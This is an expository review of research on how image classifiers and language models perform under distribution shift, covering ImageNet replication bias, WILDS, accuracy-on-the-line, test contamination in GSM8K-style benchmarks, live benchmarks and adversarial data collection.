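Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder pictures and supported this with an experiment. Workers had looked at grids of 48 pictures with the name of a category and marked those that belonged to it. The share of workers who marked a picture is its selection frequency. The researchers drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed mislabelled pictures from all of them. The first set matched the selection frequencies of the original test set, with an average of 0.73, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points. The second used pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7, with an average of 0.85, and accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The third used the most frequently selected pictures in each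 category, with an average of 0.93, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points.

A data-cleaning choice that few readers of a benchmark table would ask about changed the average score by 14 points. That is about as large as the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet networks that Recht and colleagues tested.

### Why the copy was harder than the original

The first of those test sets was supposed to match the original in selection frequency, so its pictures should have been equally easy for people to recognise. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching procedure itself had made the two sets differ in how easily people could recognise their pictures.

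Recht's team showed each picture to about ten workers, which gives only a noisy measurement of the share of all workers who would mark it. Suppose seven out of ten workers mark a Flickr candidate. Because the candidate pool contains many poor pictures, the true rate is more likely to be 60 percent than 80 percent. For an ImageNet picture with the same score, 80 percent is more likely, because ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the poor pictures. When a replicator pairs two such pictures by their scores, the new one will therefore usually be harder.

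Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time in future flips. Checking the match with the same ten flips can't reveal the problem, which is why Recht's team did not notice it.

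In a simplified version of their model, where n workers judge each picture, the copy behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) of the pictures follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the raw candidate pool. The numbers α and β describe how selection frequencies are spread in that pool. If α = β = 2, for example, the share is 10/14, or 71 percent, with ten workers and 91 percent with 40. The share keeps rising as workers are added but never reaches 100 percent.

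Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 workers about each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original ImageNet pictures and 80.7 percent for those in the copy. Recht's team had measured 71 and 73 percent. Reweighting the copy to match the original's new selection frequencies cut the accuracy drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Correcting for the noise that remains even with 40 workers reduced the drop to 4.6 points by one statistical method and to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, by another. Engstrom's team also found the effect in Recht's own data, where matching pictures using five workers' answers instead of ten increased the drop from 12 to 14 points.

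The two papers agree on a good deal, although the correction is sometimes read as a refutation of the replication. Classifiers do score about 12 points lower on the new pictures, and Recht's team had already attributed the drop to harder pictures. Engstrom and colleagues explained where most of the extra difficulty came from. Their correction raised the score of every classifier they plotted, so it gives no reason to doubt the finding about rankings. The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences between the pictures or from overuse of the old test, and the data do not separate these.

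### ObjectNet and ImageNot

ObjectNet (2019) departs from ImageNet on purpose. Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects at home and told them to vary the background, the object's rotation and the camera angle, so a chair might be lying on its side on a bed. Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, a far larger drop than on the careful copy of ImageNet. But Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that ImageNet scores still predicted ObjectNet scores, and that the relationship was roughly linear.

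Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible, with a thousand different categories and noisy pictures from the web. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on ImageNot, rather than testing classifiers already trained on ImageNet, and found that the designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. This addresses a different question from Recht's. It suggests that ImageNet rankings favored designs that learn well from many kinds of pictures, but it doesn't show how a network trained on one kind will do on another.

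### Hospitals, cameras and years

WILDS, a collection of ten datasets by Koh and colleagues, tests models on shifts that occur in real use instead of on a deliberate copy of an existing dataset. Its tumour slides come from five hospitals and its wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and models are tested on hospitals and cameras absent from the training data. Its satellite images are split by time, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018, and a model's score is its accuracy in the world region where it performs worst.

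With ordinary training, the tumour detector was right on about 93 percent of slides from the hospitals it was trained on and about 70 percent of slides from the new one. For the wildlife pictures, the F1 score fell from about 47 to about 31. This score reflects both missed animals and false identifications, and here it gives each species equal weight. Koh and colleagues left out some other shifts because accuracy barely dropped, including shifts to product reviews from other categories and later periods.

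By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for training models to work in new domains, including invariant risk minimisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested a range of these methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), using a common set of datasets and tools called DomainBed. When they tuned ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data, as carefully as the other methods, it performed just as well. Koh and colleagues also found that existing methods did not close the performance gaps in WILDS.

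The earlier successes may owe a lot to how people tuned the methods. Every method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that people choose by comparing scores on some set of data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) examined this choice on Colored MNIST, a version of the digit task in which colour predicts the answer in training but the relation changes in the test. When the experimenter chose the settings using data from the training domains, no special method did significantly better than ordinary training. The gains appeared only when the experimenter chose the settings by their score on the test domain. Most papers proposing such methods chose settings this way, but in practice nobody has labelled data from a new domain in advance.

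### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how general the regularity in Recht's results was. They trained or collected more than 3,000 models, tested each on data from its training distribution and on shifted data, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other. They first applied the probit transform to both accuracies, which replaces a percentage with the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 98 percent becomes about 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

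On many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. R², the share of the variation in the new scores that a line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models on another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet, and 0.984 on the WILDS satellite images. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture like the most similar training pictures, fell on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for longer, or on anything from 1 to 80 percent of the CIFAR-10 data, moved it along the line but not off it.

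Miller and colleagues found scores that were far apart but still highly predictable from each other. The bound of Ben-David and his co-authors gives no reason to expect this, because it permits almost any score when the domains are far apart.

A model's *effective robustness* is how far its score on the shifted data exceeds the score predicted by the line for models trained only on the standard data. On the rebuilt ImageNet, Recht's fitted line predicts a new score of 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63 percent, for a model that scores 75 percent on the old test. If the model scores 70 percent, its effective robustness is about 7 points. A model that scores 82 percent on the old test and 71 percent on the new one does slightly better on the new pictures, but its effective robustness is about zero because the line predicts about 71 percent.

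Taori and colleagues applied this standard to 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some with artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated weather, and some with natural ones. Robustness to the artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to the natural ones. Most techniques meant to make models robust did not help with natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap in accuracy.

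### Where the line breaks

In Miller's experiments, accuracy on familiar data most clearly failed to predict accuracy on new data in the WILDS tumour dataset. Models that were about 95 percent accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent at the new hospital. Someone who chose a model by its accuracy at the familiar hospitals could therefore have picked one that was only guessing at the new one. The spread remained high when each model's accuracy was averaged over ten training runs.

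The linear fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added independently to every pixel, where R² was only 0.44. In Miller and colleagues' theory about this case, the inputs of two categories form two round clouds of points in a d-dimensional space, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the clouds' distance from their midpoint by α, multiplies their width by γ, and pushes them in a random direction. Miller and colleagues proved that the transformed accuracies then lie close to a line with slope α/γ, and that deviations from it shrink like 1/√d. This is because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to anything a given classifier relies on, so the push hardly favours one classifier over another.

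For example, if α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the accuracy of one classifier falls from 98 percent to about 92 percent, and that of another falls from 84 percent to about 76 percent.

The proof fails if the shift is related to the models, which could happen if an adversary chose its direction after studying them or if the pretraining data contained information about that direction. It also fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Pixel noise does this because it is equally strong in every direction, while the variation in real pictures is not. Miller and colleagues therefore made noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 pictures, and R² rose to 0.93. This matched the theory's prediction, though in a much simpler case than a shift to a new hospital.

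Across models, higher accuracy on the original distribution can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the training data, combined with many nuisance features irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to cause this. For linear classifiers, they proved conditions under which this combination forces a large error on shifted data.

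Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found such reversals within datasets where accuracy on unshifted and shifted data is positively correlated overall. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 classifiers and recorded which shifted test examples each one classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of a given size on which accuracy was as negatively correlated as possible with accuracy on unshifted data. They checked every subset on classifiers not used in the search.

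The largest reversal was in chest X-rays, where the classifier detected whether a scan showed any abnormality and the test scans came from a hospital system that was not in the training data. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test scans but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (77 percent). The procedure found a reversed subset containing about half of a set of online comments, but only 6 percent of a set of sketches. For wildlife cameras, the reversed subset included infrared pictures of partly hidden bobcats, while the pictures left out looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

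Salaudeen and colleagues have good evidence that the reversals are not just a product of searching through many examples for a strange subset. The reversals also held for classifiers outside the search, though more weakly when those classifiers belonged to different families of network. The subsets were also not simply the hardest examples, since the correlation was near zero on the examples that most classifiers got wrong.

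However, a correlation does not measure how much accuracy is lost. Suppose a better classifier gains 20 points on 23 percent of the scans and loses 2 points on the other 77 percent. Its overall accuracy rises by about 3 points, but most of the patients are slightly worse off. If the loss were 10 points, overall accuracy would fall. The correlation can therefore be strongly positive over the whole test and negative on most of it only if the typical loss there is small compared with the gain elsewhere. A small loss can still matter if it falls on particular patients, and the paper reports that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different examples. In the published version they wrote that it "can be" one, which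 fits their evidence better.

### What CLIP had already covered

The most prominent models above the line were versions of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each category, without any training on ImageNet. It did far better on sketches and other unusual versions of ImageNet than its ImageNet score predicted, but on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models only slightly above the line.

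Fang and colleagues (2022) tested which part of CLIP's training made it robust to distribution shift. The factors they considered included the amount of data, the use of captions, the training objective and the variety of the images. In controlled comparisons, variety accounted for nearly all of the effect. That agrees with Taori's earlier finding, but it allows two interpretations. Varied images may teach a network something general about objects, which it then applies to styles that were not in its training data. Or the web may contain so many sketches that they are not a distribution shift for CLIP.

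Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second interpretation by removing pictures from the training data. In 2023, they removed the web pictures most similar to those in the test sets, until the remaining ones were no more similar to the tests than ImageNet's own training pictures are. Models trained on the remaining pictures kept most of their advantage, so near-copies of the test pictures could not explain it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed whole styles, so that a network trained only on natural photographs had to classify drawings, paintings and other renditions. A significant part of the performance disappeared. Together, the studies suggest that CLIP needed drawings in its training data to classify drawings well, but not near-copies of the ones in the test.

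The distinction between coverage and generalisation may not matter to somebody who wants to classify drawings, since both are equally useful when the deployment data resembles the training data. It does matter to somebody who wants to infer from CLIP's success that it will handle an imaging technique that is rare on the web. Miller and colleagues' pretraining results also suggest that coverage matters. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from other networks on wildlife camera images but not on satellite images. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

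It remains hard to establish that test pictures are new to a web-trained model. *OODBench* attempts this for vision-language models. For models with public training data, it estimates how much the test pictures overlap in meaning with that data and finds the overlap negligible. For closed models, it treats a consistent fall in accuracy as evidence that the pictures were unfamiliar. This evidence is weak, because hard but familiar pictures would produce the same fall. The benchmark also cannot test whether unfamiliar pictures lower the accuracy of closed models, because it uses lower accuracy to identify those pictures. Salaudeen and colleagues faced the same uncertainty about training data when they tested vision-language models on their reversed subsets. The correlations were positive again, from 0.62 to 1.00, but they declined to call this robustness because the models might have trained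 on the public datasets in question, or might never have trained on either side of the split.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital that wants to use a tumour detector has plenty of its own slides but few labels for them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy on new data using only the inputs and the model's outputs.

One family of methods uses the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled pictures. If a classifier is right on 90 percent of its labelled validation pictures, the tester finds the level that its confidence exceeds on 90 percent of the validation pictures. She then counts how many of the new, unlabelled pictures it classifies with confidence above that level. If 75 percent are above it, she predicts 75 percent accuracy. This works if the classifier's confidence falls at about the same rate as its accuracy.

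Another family of methods compares models with each other. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a linear relationship between how often two models give the same answer on familiar data and how often they do so on shifted data. Where accuracy also follows a line, as in Miller's work, the two lines nearly coincide. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a tester can draw the agreement line and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted data. Like Miller's line, the method is unreliable when accuracies do not fall on a line, and a tester without labels from the new hospital cannot directly check whether they do.

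*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Earlier papers had mostly tested their methods on artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. Most of the ten methods ranked performance well on those corruptions, but the ten generally failed on natural shifts, including new cameras, backgrounds and demographic groups.

This is roughly what one would expect from the theorems on domain adaptation. Noise and blur remove information from a picture, and a classifier with less information will often be less confident. But a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them may label a horse in a meadow as a cow with no loss of confidence. Methods of this kind can still serve as an alarm, since a sharp fall in confidence is a reason to start labelling data. But the results of Yu and colleagues give little support to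 treating steady confidence as a sign that the classifier is still accurate.

### Why rankings travel better than scores

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how scores could fall by 12 points while the order survives. Give each classifier a single number s for its skill and each picture a number τ for its difficulty. The chance that the classifier gets the picture right is Φ(s − τ), where Φ turns standard deviations on a bell curve back into percentages. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

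Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Two classifiers with skills of 1 and 1.5 have accuracies of 76 and 86 percent on a test with μ = 0 and σ = 1. If a second team collects pictures that are harder by half a unit, so that μ = 0.5, the accuracies fall to 64 and 76 percent. The order stays the same, as it would for any other values of μ and σ, because higher skill always gives higher accuracy. The gap grows from about 10 points to 12, and Recht's team also found wider gaps on their new test sets. On the probit scale, the relation between the old and new accuracies is exactly linear.

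A score depends on both the classifier and how hard the curators happened to make the test, but that difficulty is the same for all classifiers tested on the same pictures. A noisy count of workers' clicks could therefore move every ImageNet score by several points while barely changing the ranking.

Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation. It assumes that one number can describe a classifier's skill, which is not always so. One tumour detector might rely on the shape of the cells and be right 90 percent of the time at every hospital. Another might also use the colour of the stain at the training hospitals, and be right 95 percent of the time there but 70 percent elsewhere. Tests at the training hospitals would then favour the detector that does worse everywhere else. Accuracies before and after a shift fall close to a line when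 models differ mainly in how good they are, as they seem to on the rebuilt ImageNet. The relationship weakens or reverses when models also rely on different features and the shift affects those features unequally.

A line fitted to the scores of hundreds of models also does little to predict which of two models with similar scores will do better on new data. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the model that had ranked first came third and the one that had ranked fourth came first, both scoring 72.2 percent to the nearest tenth. Developers mostly argue over differences of this size. Their customers often need to know whether even the best model is good enough to use, and that requires a score on their own pictures.

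## Language models on altered, fresh and adversarial tests

Recht's team knew that the ImageNet classifiers had trained on ImageNet, so it could be fairly sure that its own pictures were new to them. People who test a language model usually can't be sure that their questions are new to it, because few companies publish their training text. Test contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in the training data, can raise a model's score without making the model any better at new questions.

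Even when a model's training data is public, it can be hard to tell whether the model trained on a particular test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) worked partly with OLMo2, a family of models whose training data anyone can download, but could not establish whether the models had trained on the study's test sets. Most ways of searching so large a corpus need a massive index, and two published methods for detecting memorised text gave no clear answer in most cases.

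Testers therefore look for questions that were probably not in the training text. They can rewrite a familiar test, wait for questions that appear after a model's training ends, or ask people to invent questions that the model gets wrong. These methods make exact copies unlikely, but a new question can still closely resemble an old one.

### A twin of a familiar test

In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems for schoolchildren that need only basic arithmetic. By mid-2024, the top models scored above 95 percent. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a matching test, GSM1k, to find out how much of that success came from contamination (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

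The writers used no language models. They looked at three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote new ones that took the same number. Other workers then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang's team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts, choosing them so that their answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

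To check that GSM1k was no harder than GSM8K, the team showed workers four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and asked them to pick the odd one out. They picked correctly 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 from GSM1k. Fourteen people are too few to detect a small difference in difficulty, but their results show no sign of a large one.

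Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that answers 80 percent of problems correctly, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 3 points on tests of this size. Almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. A difference in difficulty would not explain this pattern, because a harder test should have lowered the scores of models with similar GSM8K results by similar amounts.

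Memorisation explains part of it. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and text from its training data tends to get a higher one. Zhang and colleagues calculated how probable each model made the GSM8K test questions, per character, and compared this with the model's drop on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36. (Elsewhere in the paper the same figure appears as the squared correlation, which would mean a stronger relationship.)

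The Llemma models were an exception. They assigned fairly high probability to the GSM8K questions, a few of which are in their public training data, but did about as well on the twin test. Another exception, a version of Mistral trained with a reward model for mathematics, had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign especially high probability to the test questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model leaked information about how to solve GSM8K problems. Developers can also fit a model to a test indirectly, by collecting training data that resembles the test or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best.

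The strong models might have done well on the twin because their makers removed the original test from the training data, or because the models had learned enough arithmetic that contamination didn't matter. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. Phi-2's score fell by 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so even the models with large drops had not merely memorised answers.

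### The same problem with new details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, also from 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each.

In one problem from GSM-Symbolic, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The template behind it might be "x, then y, then twice x", with the answer 3x + y. If Sofia picks 31 plums, then 47, then twice 31, the same reasoning gives 140. Adding that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average doesn't change Oliver's total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted those five and answered 185.

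The following are the models' accuracies, in percent, on the original problems, on versions with new names and numbers, on versions with two more clauses that affect the answer, and on versions with an irrelevant clause.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
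| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results to mean that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Some of the columns support that conclusion better than others.

The effect of new names and numbers is the least certain. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range of scores on the altered ones, often by more than one standard deviation. The significance test used by Mirzadeh and colleagues treats the original score as exact, but a score of 85 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Ivanova and colleagues objected to this in 2025 and proposed a test that allows for the uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their assumptions but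 concede that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

Adding two relevant clauses to a problem makes it longer and harder, so one would expect accuracy to fall for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes, whether or not it reasons.

The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. GPT-4o scored 32 points lower than on the version with only new names and numbers, a drop too large to be statistical noise. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, mostly did not help. But some of the clauses can reasonably be read as relevant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader who assumes that people mention things for a reason might well subtract it. The test therefore measures both reasoning and guessing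 what the questioner meant.

### Newer models on altered problems

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. Golsefid gave the resulting 4,473 questions to two models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two weaker ones, GPT-4o-mini and Phi4-mini. A model "collapses" at the lowest level of severity where its accuracy falls below 80 percent of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. For example, a model that starts at 95 percent collapses when its accuracy falls below 76 percent.

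The stronger models handled paraphrases, spelling mistakes and layout changes well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant sentences and padding well, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply on them. Gemini's result suggests progress on the weakness that Mirzadeh and colleagues found, although Golsefid's added sentences may be less misleading than those used by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who never released their irrelevant-clause questions.

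The performance of all four models collapsed when the problem came with a contradictory instruction, such as an order to disregard the task. This may not be a failure of reasoning, since the model also has to decide which instruction to follow. The other weakness they shared is easier to interpret. When a question had an impossible premise, the models tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They reliably refused questions that lacked essential information or that cited made-up evidence.

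Tests with other alterations also give mixed results:

- In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which alters problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, in 13 ways, all the models handled changes of wording relatively well. Closed models mostly held up under the other changes too. Models with public weights did much worse when the text was distorted or encoded visually, and some, including Qwen3, scored zero on certain tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from 2026, was an exception, with an average drop of 52 percent.
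- *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90 to 70 percent, even when it wrote out its reasoning.
- *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compares ways of prompting a model on GSM-Symbolic. The least robust was to have the model write a program and let a computer run it. If the program misrepresents the problem, the computer executes the mistake perfectly, whereas a model reasoning in words may still recover.

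Golsefid describes many of the alterations in the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* as ciphers and reversals, which are far from anything a user would type. A model may fail on a reversed problem because it can't read the text, so the failure is weak evidence of poor mathematical ability.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked inside a model for the cause of the irrelevant-clause mistake. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024 that processes text through 80 layers, and they had to recreate the irrelevant-clause problems. By about layer 22, the names and objects in the story could no longer be read from the model's internal state at the point where it was about to answer. The numbers appeared there around layer 40, and the final answer emerged after that, by layer 80.

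Between layers 22 and 36, the model determines which operations to perform. Qu and Gomes showed this by running it on pairs of problems that differed by one required step and copying its internal state for the question from the first problem into the second. Before layer 22, this transferred the first problem's plan completely. By layer 36, the effect had fallen to about a fifth, because the model had already extracted a plan from the second problem's question.

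The irrelevant clause causes failures at this planning stage. Qu and Gomes identified a small set of components, some of which push the model towards the wrong plan and others away from it. Strengthening the second group fixed 51 percent of the failures, and disabling either group on problems that the model normally solves made its accuracy collapse. So the model does have an orderly procedure for solving word problems, and distraction disrupts one part of it. "Reasoning or pattern matching" therefore seems a poor choice of alternatives, at least for this model.

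### Models trained from scratch

Altered tests don't show what data a model was trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on artificial data, so they knew exactly how the test data differed from the training data.

The inputs are strings of letters, and there are two operations. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer. Writing the intermediate string imitates chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out its steps.

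The model got 100 percent of the test strings entirely right when they used combinations it had trained on. Zhao and colleagues then trained a model on rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate, and tested it on shift–shift. Its training had included both operations, but only 0.01 percent of its responses were entirely right. No responses were entirely right when the test included an operation absent from training.

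On an unfamiliar combination of familiar operations, the models wrote correct reasoning steps but gave the wrong answer, because they followed the most similar combination from training. A model trained only on rotate–shift and tested on shift–rotate wrote the wrong steps but got every answer right, because the order of those two operations does not affect the result. For example, APPLE becomes CCYRN either way.

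Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their theorem bounds a model's expected test loss by its training loss plus 2BΔ plus a term for sampling error, where B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of inputs. But if every test task is a combination that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem is therefore consistent with failure on new combinations but does not predict it, and the evidence for failure comes from the experiments.

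Small models trained on letter puzzles may not represent large ones trained on the web. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this concern by training models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and by fine-tuning existing models of 8 and 14 billion, where they found the same dependence on the training distribution. But the existing models had already been trained on web text, so the researchers could not know exactly how the test inputs differed from everything those models had seen in training.

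The variety of the data may matter more than the size of the model. Training on three combinations of two operations gives a model little evidence that operations can be combined freely. Web text contains a vast number of combined operations, so a model trained on it might learn the general rule. Rosenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about invariant risk minimisation, which needs many different environments and gains nothing from more data of the same kind. In Zhao's experiments, the model quickly learned the missing combination when that combination made up 0.015 percent of further training data. Zhao's results are good evidence that writing out steps does not by itself make a model generalise, but weaker evidence about what a widely trained model will do. For simple arithmetic, the strong models' success on GSM1k suggests that such models can generalise.

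### Problems newer than the model

Another way to get unfamiliar questions is to use ones published after a model's training ended. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes problems from programming contests and records the date of each. LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues introduced the same year, draws on recent competitions, research papers and news, and replaces its questions regularly. Newer projects include SWE-rebench, which gathers recent software tasks, and MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place.

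Suppose a model trained on data through June solves 60 percent of the contest problems from January to June and 45 percent of those from July to December. The natural explanation is that solutions to the earlier problems were in the training data and inflated the score by 15 points.

The later problems may have been harder. To check, a tester can run an older model whose training data ended before January, so that all the problems are new to it. If that model falls from 50 to 38 percent, harder problems account for about 12 of the 15 points, leaving only about 3 to attribute to contamination. This correction assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by about the same amount. It is also noisy, since with 100 problems in each half-year, the standard error of the 15-point drop alone is about 7 points. If the problems after June were easier instead, they would hide contamination.

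Testing several models with different training cutoffs is more informative. A change in difficulty should affect all the models from the same month, while contamination should make each model's score fall at its own cutoff. Comparing problems from different sources also helps. Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that appeared on LeetCode after about September 2023, but changed little on problems from other sites. A general weakness on recent problems would not produce that difference.

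MathArena compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, using human contestants' results to adjust for the difference in difficulty. It found strong signs that models had trained on the 2024 problems.

Testing a model on questions published after its training cutoff rules out only some kinds of contamination. Companies often continue training on new instructions and solutions after the main corpus ends, so the announced cutoff may be too early. A new contest problem may also need the same trick as many old ones. A high score on it is evidence against copied answers, but does not show how the model would do on a new kind of problem. Publication also makes questions available for training later models. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, after which nobody can assume that it is new to later models.

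### People who try to fool the model

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) proposed collecting test data from people who are looking for a model's mistakes. On its website, a person writes an input and gives the correct answer, and the model responds at once. If the model is wrong, other people check that the example is valid. Developers then train a better model on the new examples, and another round begins.

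The site began with four tasks. One was natural language inference, in which the system judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. People wrote about 170,000 examples for this task, and 33 percent of them led to confirmed errors by the model. The figure was 34 percent for answering questions about a passage, 35 percent for judging whether a text is positive, and 44 percent for detecting hate speech. Models that scored over 90 percent on standard inference tests got no more than 50 percent on the second and third rounds of an earlier adversarial collection.

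These percentages depend on how hard people try to fool the models and how good they are at it, so they don't estimate how often the models fail in use. A model could be wrong on a third of the attempts to fool it but on only one in a hundred ordinary inputs. Kiela and colleagues chose the method because they consider the worst case more important than the average for systems in critical use.

The method can also produce strange data. Dynabench's organisers cite a study in which training a question-answering model only on adversarial examples made it worse on ordinary ones, while training on both kinds preserved its ordinary performance. To get more natural text for the sentiment task, the organisers had some people edit a real product review instead of writing from scratch. The edited sentences were more varied than the invented ones.

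Another problem is that people find the weaknesses of the particular model they are testing, which a later model may not share. Kiela and colleagues recommend running several different models at once, and testing new models on all earlier rounds as well as on ordinary test sets. The hate-speech task gives some evidence that repeated rounds can help on tests from outside the site. After four rounds, the model scored 94 percent on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. But adversarial data is expensive. An adversarial inference example cost about a dollar, compared with 50 to 64 cents for an ordinary one, and the cost rises as models become harder to fool.

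### How many rounds are worth running

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how far repeated rounds could reduce a model's errors under very favourable conditions. They assumed that people can sample perfectly from the inputs a classifier gets wrong, and that developers can always build a classifier whose error is at most ε on whatever data they have. They also assumed that a perfect classifier exists, though developers may never find it. Each round adds the latest classifier's errors to the data, with equal weight for the original data and each batch of errors. The final prediction is a vote across the classifiers from all rounds.

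Three rounds reduce the error from about ε to about ε². The vote is wrong only when at least two of the three classifiers are wrong on the same input. Suppose the original data has the same distribution as the inputs of interest. The first classifier is then wrong on at most a share ε of those inputs, and its errors make up half the data for the second classifier. The second classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of its own data, so it is wrong on at most a share 2ε of that half. The two are therefore wrong together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of inputs. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third classifiers and 6ε² for the second and third, or 11ε² in total. If ε is 1 percent, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11 percent of inputs.

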